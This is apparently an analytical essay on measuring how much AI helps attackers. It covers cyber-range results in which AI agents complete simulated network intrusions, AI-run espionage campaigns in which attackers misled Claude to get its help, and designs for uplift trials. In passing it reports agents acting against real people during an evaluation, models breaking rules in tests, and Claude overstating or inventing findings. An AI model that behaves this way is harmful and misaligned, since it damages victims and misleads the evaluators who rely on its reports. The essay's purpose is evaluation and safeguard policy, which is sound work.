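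This objection is sound, and it also applies to the 2025 trial. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and tested the tasks separately, so even a high success rate would not have shown that novices could complete the whole process. But the objection doesn't show that the remaining barriers are as hard to overcome with AI as without it, since attackers could spend the time they save in the laboratory on those barriers.

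Righetti warned that AI systems might soon match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly precautions. If the systems were dangerous by then, no test would be ready to prove it. Righetti proposed agreeing in advance on a result that would justify action, then designing a test that could produce it. Ideally, this would be a trial in which novices carry out the entire process themselves with a fixed budget and time limit. Such a trial would also capture the benefit of moving effort between stages.

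Righetti later became a senior author on the laboratory trial and drew another lesson from it in the post for METR: companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards take months to develop. The post also recommends large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model. Waiting months between large trials is safe only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published a model for anyone to download.

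The same post stresses that the trial directly tested only whether AI lets novices do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. It calls for pilot studies of experts to begin now, although expert teams are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define. Such studies would also include the people likely to gain most from saved time.

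## Cyber ranges and what autonomous runs leave out

The trials so far mostly compared people who had AI with people who did not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests AI agents working alone, by having them attack simulated company networks. An agent that reaches the final goal has managed every step and every transition between steps, which no set of separate tests can show. But because no person is involved, these runs don't show how an attacker would help a stuck agent or use the hours it saves.

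### A hardened network solved on first use

On December 1, 2026, AISI published its first results from Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Unlike an earlier range, Zero Energy has no route that AISI planted for models to find, and its security controls are stronger.

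Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median times and costs:

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer.

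Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would manage this about one time in twenty. Even so, 78% would be far better than GPT-5.6 Sol's result, although AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a bigger budget or different prompts.

AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking help in public use, so the results describe the models' abilities and not what an ordinary customer could get from them. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). They started roughly where an attacker who had already got in would, though without login credentials, so the result is weak evidence about breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next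 version of the range.

### Steps completed and attacks finished

AISI's two older ranges are more useful for comparing stage scores with whole attacks, because models often completed only part of them. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control. Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each run had a limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate range rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. The best single run at any token limit completed 22 steps. On the industrial range, the most recent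 models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

No model finished either range during the period, so only the step count showed progress. But counting steps can exaggerate how much of an attack a model has done. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), which the researchers estimated would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. By that estimate, the first 22 steps would take an average of about 16 minutes each and the last ten about 48 minutes each. These estimates are rough, since AISI later estimated 20 hours for the whole attack.

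Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The three successful runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. A model that stopped at step 22 every time would have the same average without ever completing an attack.

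GPT-5.5 also averaged about 22 steps, as The Decoder reported. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives its first result as 2 completions in 10 attempts. By May, AISI had raised the figure to 3 and tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* contains the updated results:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
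|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. If two equally capable versions had nine successes between them in twenty total runs, their scores would differ by at least this much more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because no model had finished that range before.

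### Failures that only a chain reveals

Over a long attack, small differences in per-step reliability produce large differences in how often an agent finishes. Suppose an agent has the same chance of success at each of 32 steps and stops at its first failure. It needs a 96.3% success rate per step to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. An evaluator who tested each step five times would see a perfect score on most steps for an agent at either rate. Real steps vary in difficulty, and agents tend to fail at the same few, but an evaluator would still struggle to distinguish the two agents with a set of short tests.

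Agents can also fail when moving from one stage to the next. A test of a single stage usually gives the model what the earlier stages would have produced. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop a working exploit for a vulnerability it has been told about. In a range, the agent has to find what it needs, recognise that it is useful and still remember it hours later. An agent could pass separate tests of finding a password and using one, then fail in a range because it didn't realise it could use the password it had found.

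Testing a chain of steps can also hide a model's abilities. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to Cooling Tower's industrial equipment, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. Testing the later steps separately would have given more evidence about that ability, and could also have indicated what the model might do after a person had helped it past the obstacle.

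### Token budgets and effort within a run

A token budget constrains an agent somewhat as limited hours constrain a person. In the study of seven models, raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this gain. If Opus 4.6 improved by the full 59%, its average would rise from 9.8 steps to 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI reported in April for runs of up to 100 million tokens.

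Ten times as many tokens therefore produced far less than ten times as many steps. One long run would still get deeper on average than ten short runs using the same number of tokens, even though at these averages the short runs would complete 98 steps in total, compared with about 16 for the long run. Most of the 98 would be the same early steps repeated. Adding up steps across runs thus has the same fault as adding up findings in the penetration testing trial, where the autonomous run found a lot but went no deeper.

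An agent that uses few tokens on the early steps of a range has more left for a difficult later step. It can't carry tokens over between AISI's separate tasks, because AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time.

A new model that handles early steps more efficiently may therefore finish a range more often even if it is no better at the later ones. The published charts plot average steps completed against total tokens, so they don't show how many tokens each agent used at each step.

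AISI expected the performance of the models it tested in spring 2026 to keep improving with token budgets above 100 million, so an unfinished run may only show that the agent ran out of tokens.

### Older tests no longer separate the best models

Ranges became more important as simpler tests became too easy for models. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted Armadin co-founder David Slater, who called public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated", meaning that the best systems score too high for the tests to distinguish them. His company's agents had beaten all of them within four weeks. Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so it has an interest in saying that ordinary tests are no longer enough, but AISI found much the same. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates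 are so high that AISI can't calculate how long a task the models can handle.

The longest of those six tasks would take an expert about 12 hours. Yet the two versions of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in only 3 and 6 of 10 attempts, so near-perfect scores on separate tasks overstated what the model could do on its own. Models can also rank differently on separate tasks than on a range. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks (71.4% against 68.6%, according to Digital Watch), but it did not finish The Last Ones more often.

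Some evaluators have responded by making the targets more realistic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a suite in which models attack real commercial software and hardware with nothing planted in them. Slater also wants tests to measure how much effort or money an attack takes, much as Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommended.

### Missing defenders and other limits

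The older ranges are easier than many real networks because they have no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. For this reason, AISI said in April that it couldn't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The attack chains also begin at initial network access, as AISI explained in July, so a completed run does not include getting into the network.

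Zero Energy fills only some of these gaps. It has automated security controls, but no security team watches the network and responds. It therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause real damage. It is also smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an agent has less to search through but also fewer ways in.

The range has no internet access, which makes it less like a real attack and probably holds the models back. AISI used to allow internet access in some cyber tests because attackers have it. In August it disclosed that agents in one evaluation had acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls AISI introduced before resuming most of its tests. Models can also distort the scores by breaking rules during tests,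 as The Decoder reported of AISI's cyber evaluations and METR (2026) found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI calls the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the models' abilities, since more tokens or better tools could take them further. But the models might succeed less often against a real company, where a security team could stop attacks that nobody interrupted in the range.

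### What a person could add

AISI has favoured automated tests from the beginning. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a February 2025 talk, one of its staff explained that the institute often has only a short time to study a model before release. A $168 run that needs no volunteers suits that schedule much better than a months-long trial. But an automated run leaves out two ways a person could make an attack more successful.

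The first is rescuing a stalled run. Seven of the ten attempts by the April version of Mythos Preview failed. If a person had restarted half of those seven and they had then reached the end, the completion rate would have risen from 30% to 65%, a gain about as large as the one AISI saw between the two versions of the model. The one-half is hypothetical, since nobody measured how many runs a person could rescue.

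Inside a range, starting again works nearly as well as recognising a failing approach early. If each fresh attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of three will succeed 66% of the time. This works partly because AISI resets the network, so a failed attempt doesn't make the next one harder. On a defended network, a failure could alert the security team, and recognising a failing approach early would be worth more. Testing without defenders may therefore understate the value of human judgement.

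The second contribution is using the time saved. The run that completed 22 of the 32 steps did work that would have taken an expert about six hours, but an evaluator counting only finished attacks would score it as zero. A person who took over at that point would have eight hours of work left and, with the original 14 hours still available, could spend 1.75 times as long on each remaining step. How much this would help depends on whether more time would improve the results of those steps, and the person would first have to spend some of that time finding out what the agent had done.

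The completion rate is the better measure of what an agent can do alone, but a step count converted into expert hours comes closer to measuring how much effort the agent could save someone.

### Does full autonomy make people irrelevant?

If an agent can carry out an entire attack, there may be no human effort left to reallocate. Growiec's model supports this objection, since in it human work loses its importance once machines can do both complementary sub-tasks. The Zero Energy range also supports it, because a person can hardly raise a model's chance of success there when the model succeeds in all 12 runs.

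The objection is weaker for the models that attackers can freely use. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards and limits the more permissive version to approved security users. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, but in July AISI estimated that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on offensive cyber tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a leading open-weight model with a closed one from June on three new ranges with stronger security. The two models performed about equally well, and neither finished the hardest range, so human help could still determine whether an attack on a similar target succeeds.

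Partial automation could be a short phase for any particular kind of target, although networks with active defenders may take agents longer. About 20 months passed between GPT-4o, which averaged fewer than two steps on The Last Ones, and the first complete run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, released that September, solved it in every completed run.

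An agent that gets a perfect score on a range has still completed only part of a campaign. AISI chooses the target, gives the agent a goal and ends the test when the agent reaches it. A real attacker also has to decide whom to attack and why, prepare the operation, and turn access into money, intelligence or damage. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The consultancy Booz Allen presents autonomous hacking as an established fact, but its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) still describes people stepping in at critical decision points.

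Even if people still have a role in an attack, spending saved effort on that role may not help much. If choosing a target takes ten minutes, another ten hours may not improve the choice much. Cyber ranges don't include work outside the network, so they can't show whether that work would benefit from more time.

Recent attacks suggest that saving effort can matter even when the tools give attackers no new abilities. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that the agents' tools were already available to a typical attacker and the weaknesses they exploited weren't new, but that the speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks had changed. These changes are closer to making more attempts than to making each one better, but an evaluator looking only for new abilities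 could miss either kind of gain.

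## What reported campaigns show about the division of work

Reports on real campaigns cover attackers who choose their own targets and decide what to hand over to AI, whereas trials use volunteers and cyber ranges usually involve no people. Most of these reports come from the AI companies whose services the attackers used, and a few come from victims. They contain a lot about what AI did, less about how people spent their time, and hardly anything about how the same people worked before they had AI.

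### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to try to break into the networks of about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

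Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself, and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. People chose the targets and misled Claude about the purpose of the work. They also approved the move from reconnaissance to an active attack, the use of stolen login details, and the choice of which data to take. Anthropic doesn't report how many times people made these decisions.

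The report gives times for two parts of the operation. In one, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, the AI worked for two to six hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. If the shortest AI times are matched with the shortest human times, and the longest with the longest, people accounted for only about 3% to 5% of the working time. The overall human share of 10% to 20% must include other human work or measure effort in some other way.

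Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, number and pattern of requests to Claude. It could see much less of the work done elsewhere, such as building the software that coordinated the agents. Checking results also took effort, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. Anthropic didn't publish the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

Even an exact percentage for the human share of the work wouldn't show whether people moved their effort. Suppose a team used to spend 100 hours on a campaign, 40 of them on the later stages. With AI, the team might spend all 100 hours on the later stages while the AI does the equivalent of 900 hours of other work. Or the team might work for only 10 hours while the AI does the equivalent of 90. The human share is 10% in both cases, but the hours people spend on the later stages rise from 40 to 100 in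 the first and fall to 10 or fewer in the second.

The order of the work is slight evidence against reallocation. People were most involved at the start, and the AI had the most freedom near the end, when it was collecting and sorting stolen data. But Anthropic also saw signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Those teams may have done a lot of careful work by hand, though they may have worked the same way before the group had AI.

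### Two campaigns that relied on people

A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026) described a Russian campaign in Latin America in which people did most of the work that the public saw. The campaign aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Its operators ran a supposed research institute with paid local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports OpenAI's view that these employees produced most of the institute's content as original work.

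The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them using its models to make campaign material. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes some exceptions, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

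OpenAI rated the campaign's impact at 5 on a scale of 1 to 6, on which few campaigns score above 2. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, which are better evidence of impact than the operators' own reports. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) notes that the operators used the chatbot to update their bosses. That gave them a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI found links to a known Russian organisation but didn't firmly attribute the campaign to it.

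This division of work is consistent with saved effort going to the bottleneck, but it doesn't show that this happened. In 2024, KQED quoted OpenAI's Ben Nimmo as saying that AI helped influence campaigns produce more content but didn't solve their main problem, which was getting it in front of people in a credible way. The Russian operators used AI for paperwork and relied on people for credibility. But the institute's employees were there because someone paid them, not because ChatGPT had freed their time. ChatGPT saved time for the operators who wrote the reports, and nobody knows what they did with it. OpenAI, as quoted by Antoniuk, compared the operation to complex influence operations from before AI, with some of the workflows made easier. If that is right, the group might have divided the work in much the same way without ChatGPT.

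The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, also involved a lot of human preparation. Binance says the attackers spent months getting into its systems before they took $6.34 billion (Slashdot, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool*, 2026). The company's account includes a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools (Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026). *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers.

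It is unclear how much AI mattered here. The only AI on that list is the victim's own tool, and the list doesn't show whether the attackers used AI themselves. Binance also has an interest in presenting the attackers as unusually capable. It could examine its own systems, but those don't record how the attackers divided their time.

The months of preparation don't establish that AI had given the attackers more time for the difficult part, since such groups may prepare for that long whatever tools they have. The Record describes a similar effort before another theft linked to North Korea, in which attackers took more than $280 million from the cryptocurrency platform Drift. They first approached Drift's staff at a conference about six months before the theft and kept meeting them at industry events in several countries.

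### Which stages attackers bring to AI

Larger collections of cases give a better idea of what is common. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorted their activity by the tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. About 69% of the accounts used AI to develop attack tools or other capabilities, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. Four tactics used late in an attack made up 8.7% of all recorded activity.

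The records contain only what attackers asked Claude to do. AI seems to have done the early work, which would have given people more time to do the later stages themselves. But an account with no late-stage requests could belong to someone who did that work by hand, used another model for it, or never got that far.

AI use also moved slightly towards the later stages of attacks during the year. Between the first and second halves, AI use fell by 12% for developing capabilities and by 8.6% for phishing, while it rose by 8.9% and 6.2% for two activities typical of an attacker already inside a network. If this continues, human attackers will have fewer stages to move their effort to.

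Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score, and the share rated medium or higher rose from 33% to 56%. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score adds its components instead of multiplying them, so that an account can still get attention when one component is missing or unknown. Because of this, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, and the rise doesn't show that attacks improved.

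The 2025 espionage group scored 100, the maximum, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Neither a list of techniques nor a table of stage scores would have made it stand out. This supports the general point that a whole attack can be more serious than its parts suggest. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the way the group had an AI agent link the steps together, so the case doesn't support the explanation based on saved human time.

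Google's threat intelligence group has more evidence to draw on than a company that can see only its own chatbot. Its May 2026 report uses incident response work by Google's Mandiant business as well as evidence of Gemini misuse. In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that AI had made attackers more productive in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. By May, Google described attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that both criminals and state-sponsored groups increasingly use AI to automate and scale their attacks.

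The newest edition, from November 16, is titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the change as a shift to autonomous attacks, and promotes a Google security product in the same announcement. A productivity gain means that attackers got more done per hour of work. It doesn't show whether they put the time they saved into the same attack, into more attacks or into neither.

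### More attacks or better attacks

To support the claim about reallocation, a report would have to follow one group before and after it adopted AI, and show that its members spent more of their own hours on later stages and that a larger share of their attempts succeeded. Evidence that the group used the saved time to repeat the same attack against more targets, with the same success rate, would count against the claim. The economic example treated these as alternative uses of the saved time, but a real group could divide the time between them.

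Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. Extra attempts would show up mainly as greater scale, and reallocated effort mainly as greater depth. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had taken.

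In the clearest case of more attacks, a Russian-speaking criminal found one approach that worked, then repeated it against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, with small changes for each. The criminal's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to get it failed.

The case of a Chinese-speaking espionage group comes closer to supporting the claim that attackers reallocate freed effort. The group targeted about 50 organisations around the world, and its AI agents searched for weaknesses and gathered information while the members were away. The members mainly developed the system, read its output and took part in intrusions, reserving their hands-on intrusion work for victims in China. AI may have done the broad search while people concentrated on a few targets. But Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates, who may never have run such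 a campaign without AI, so there may be no earlier division of work to compare with this one.

In the third case, a Russian espionage group automated much of its work, from preparing its tools to removing stolen data. People intervened in its phishing mainly to adjust the automated workflows, so some of the saved time probably went into maintaining the automation, which isn't part of any single stage of the attack. A model that allocates every saved hour to a later stage or a new attempt would omit that maintenance work.

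Influence campaigns allow a comparison of tasks within a single operation. Alongside the Russian case, OpenAI reported an Iranian one that used ChatGPT both to write batches of social media comments and to help prepare articles for publication. The comments drew few likes or replies. The operators pitched articles to editors under seven false names, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles. Antoniuk notes that one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. OpenAI rated the campaign at 4, although Johnson reports that the articles, too, often got little reaction.

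Getting articles past an editor seems to have achieved more than adding comments. But AI helped with both, and nobody measured how long the operators spent on either. DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, though their effect on public opinion remains uncertain. So even clearly better articles would not show that the campaign did more harm.

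### Why the reports can't settle the question

None of these cases shows what the same group would have done without AI. A before-and-after record would help, but it would need careful interpretation, because a group can also gain experience, money or members while it is adopting a new tool.

The reports also leave out most campaigns. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its 2026 report and that they aren't typical. Guru and colleagues picked their 832 accounts from a larger number of banned ones because they had enough information to classify the activity. Campaigns that failed early may leave too little evidence to write about, and undetected ones can't appear at all.

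Companies are probably more likely to detect attackers who use AI to make more attacks than those who use it to make better ones. Anthropic eventually detected the 2025 espionage group because of its sustained activity. An attacker who asks an AI system for a little help with research, then works slowly by hand on one target, produces far less activity to notice. Suppose 50 groups use AI to make more attacks and 50 use it to make better ones, and companies detect 40% of the first kind and 10% of the second. They would find 20 groups making more attacks and five making better ones. Anyone relying on their reports would conclude that 80% of attackers chose quantity, when only half did.

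The missing failures introduce a different error. If a group puts its saved time into a fixed stage and fails, it may never cause an incident that anyone investigates. Reports would then overrepresent groups whose extra effort succeeded. Since nobody knows the size of either error, counting the published cases of each kind wouldn't give a useful estimate.

A company that sees only its own service also can't tell what an attacker is doing after requests to its model stop. The attacker may be working by hand, using a competitor's model or not working at all. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI noted that more attackers appeared to be using several models. In its 2026 report of the same title, it said that attackers typically combine AI with older tools and may use different models at different points in their work.

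## How whole campaigns could be measured

An experiment can include a comparison group without AI, which reports on real campaigns lack. Evaluators can then take the success rate of attackers who have AI and can divide their time as they like, and subtract the success rate of similar attackers without AI. To test the claim about saved effort, they also have to find out how much of that difference comes from the AI's own work and how much from the hours it frees.

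### Splitting the gain in two

A standard way to study how a treatment works is to split its effect into an indirect effect, which passes through some intermediate factor, and a direct effect, which covers everything else (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013, *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*). Here the treatment is access to AI, and the intermediate factor is the hours the attacker spends on each stage.

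The split relies on an artificial situation in which the attacker gets AI but must still spend the same hours as before on every remaining stage. The *direct gain* is the change from having no AI to having it under that restriction. The *reallocation gain* is the further change once the attacker can use the freed hours elsewhere.

In the four-stage example, the attacker spends 10 hours on each stage and does each at a quality of 0.5. The table shows the split for three machines that could take over one stage.

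| Machine's quality | Success without AI | With AI, hours unchanged | With AI, hours free | Direct gain | Reallocation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0625 | 0.0375 | 0.089 | −0.025 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.148 | 0 | 0.086 |
| 0.6 | 0.0625 | 0.075 | 0.178 | 0.0125 | 0.103 |

Stage tests can measure at most the direct gain. A machine that only matches the attacker has a direct gain of zero, so the whole rise from 0.0625 to 0.148 comes from reallocation. The weakest machine has a negative direct gain, but the attacker still ends up better off.

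The order of the two steps changes how much of the gain is credited to each, but not the total. If the attacker moved the hours before getting the AI, nobody would do the first stage and the chance of success would fall to zero. Adding the AI would then raise it to 0.148. The AI would be credited with more than the whole gain, and moving the hours would look harmful. Imai and colleagues define both versions. Evaluators should add the AI first, because stage tests measure the effect of AI with hours unchanged.

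### Fixed hours against free hours

The most direct test would use four groups, two with AI and two without. In each pair, one group would follow a fixed schedule for every stage, while the other could divide the same total time freely. If AI helped much more when people could divide their own time, that would support the claim that stage-by-stage evaluations can miss the effect of reallocated effort.

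Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) describe this kind of design for opinion surveys in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*. The researchers fix an intermediate factor for some participants and let the others form their own view of it. The "eliminated effect" is the part of the treatment's effect that disappears when the factor is fixed. In the example with the matching machine, that would be the full 0.086.

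Searches of preprints posted since 2025 found no attack study that has made this comparison with time per stage, though an unpublished one could exist. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who run human uplift trials. Three of the 16 trials discussed were not expected to be published.

Acharya and colleagues point out that the eliminated effect can arise because the treatment changes the intermediate factor, because it works better at some levels of that factor than at others, or both. For example, if the fixed schedule left too little time to check the AI's output, AI would look less useful in that group even if nobody in the free group moved saved time to a later stage.

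*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) raises a related objection. The direct effect can depend on the level at which researchers fix the intermediate factor, so subtracting it from the total effect doesn't give a proper indirect effect. With the machine of quality 0.6, the direct gain is 0.0125 if the schedule allows 10 hours for each remaining stage, and 0.030 if it allows 13.3. The estimated reallocation gain is then 0.103 or 0.086. Researchers therefore have to choose the schedule in advance, and the most sensible choice is how people without AI divide their hours on average.

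Even that average won't suit everyone. Imai and colleagues describe a crossover design that could use each person's own division of time instead. A participant would first attack one network without AI while researchers recorded the hours spent on each stage. The participant would then attack a similar network with AI, but would have to spend the same hours on each stage. Other participants would start with AI, because practice on the first network could otherwise explain an improvement on the second.

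Strict timers may frustrate participants or interrupt their concentration, which could violate the method's assumption that fixing the hours affects the result only through the hours. Imai and colleagues suggest randomly encouraging some participants to change their behaviour instead of forcing them. In a trial of attacks, the encouragement could be a suggested schedule. But this design gives information only about people who respond to the encouragement.

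### What simpler studies can show

A two-group trial with one total time budget can measure the total gain if it counts how many participants reach the final goal. Decisions about safeguards depend mostly on this total. The penetration testing trial by Yu and colleagues came close to this design, although its testers had an open-ended task rather than a single goal. But a trial of this kind can't separate the two parts of the gain.

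Adding time logs helps, and the tools for them exist. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends recording when people start and finish tasks, how long they are idle and how often they query the AI. Tang and colleagues logged every exchange with the AI assistant in their hacking contest. In the penetration testing trial, two experts independently labelled each human intervention by activity and purpose, and a third reviewed their disagreements. Researchers could label time in the same way.

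Logs still can't show that moving hours to later stages caused better results there. Imai and colleagues show that randomising the treatment alone can't reveal even whether the indirect effect is positive or negative, unless researchers add assumptions that the experiment can't justify. For example, a skilled tester may finish the early stages quickly and also succeed at the later ones, without the first causing the second. But if logs show that people with AI spent no more time on the later stages than people without it, hours moved from earlier stages can't explain why they did better.

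This makes a small study with good logs a useful first step. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a pilot, goes further and argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do rather than aim for statistical power, because regulators don't face a single go/no-go decision. That is good advice for finding out whether anyone moves effort, but it is less convincing for a company that has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra.

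Cyber range tests could also include people. One set of runs would use the AI agent alone, as the UK AI Security Institute's tests do. In a second set, an operator could only restart or redirect the agent, and in a third, the operator could also take over the work by hand. Comparing the first two sets would show how much it helps to rescue stalled runs, and comparing the last two would show what hands-on work adds. Measuring uplift would still require a group of people working without AI.

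*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows how far whole-attack and stage-based estimates can differ. For one type of attack, multiplying the chances of success at separate stages gives a 0.084 chance that the whole attack succeeds. Results from the Institute's corporate range put that chance at 0.60, about seven times as high. The paper uses the higher figure and calls the gap an open modelling question.

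The range runs involved no people, so the gap isn't evidence of reallocated human effort. The runs also started inside the network and faced no active defenders, so they may have been easier than the attack behind the stage estimates. The 0.60 figure matches the newer Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 runs, which are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because even 26% is three times the stage-based estimate.

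### Asking experts about moved hours

Risk modellers could account for reallocation by also asking experts how an attacker would divide a fixed number of hours among the stages, first without AI and then with it. Each expert would then estimate the chance of success with AI twice, once for each division. Because the hours have to add up to the same total, the expert couldn't count the same saved hour at several stages. Modellers could check the product of the stage estimates against a separate estimate for the whole attack.

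The answers would still be opinions, but they would make the assumption visible, whereas in many models it is implicit. *Constraint Migration* (2026) proves several theorems about security work that passes through a series of stages. In its model, total output depends on the slowest stage, and speeding up any other stage does not increase it. If two stages tie as the slowest, both have to improve before output rises.

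Those theorems assume that improving one stage leaves the others unchanged, and *Constraint Migration* acknowledges that this assumption is critical. It fails when stages share staff. Suppose a team spends 10 hours a week on an easy stage and 30 on a hard one, and handles two cases in that time. If AI takes over the easy stage but everyone keeps their old role, the team still handles two cases a week. If the 10 hours move to the hard stage, it handles 2.67. Eliciting estimates for both situations would show how much of the predicted risk depends on people changing roles.

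### Measuring people and AI together

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose making harmful capability uplift a standard safety measure. They recommend at least three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools, AI alone, and people working with AI. Their main measure is an uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people alone

A second ratio divides the performance of people with AI by that of people alone or AI alone, whichever is better. A value above 1 means that the combination outperforms both, which is called synergy.

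The uplift and synergy ratios depend on what researchers count as performance. In the penetration testing trial, the mean scores give an uplift ratio of 2.5 and a synergy ratio of 0.87, so people appear to hold the AI back. The share that reached the internal network gives 4.3 for both ratios, because the AI working alone didn't get there in its single run. Evaluators interested in whole campaigns should therefore calculate the ratios from success at the final goal.

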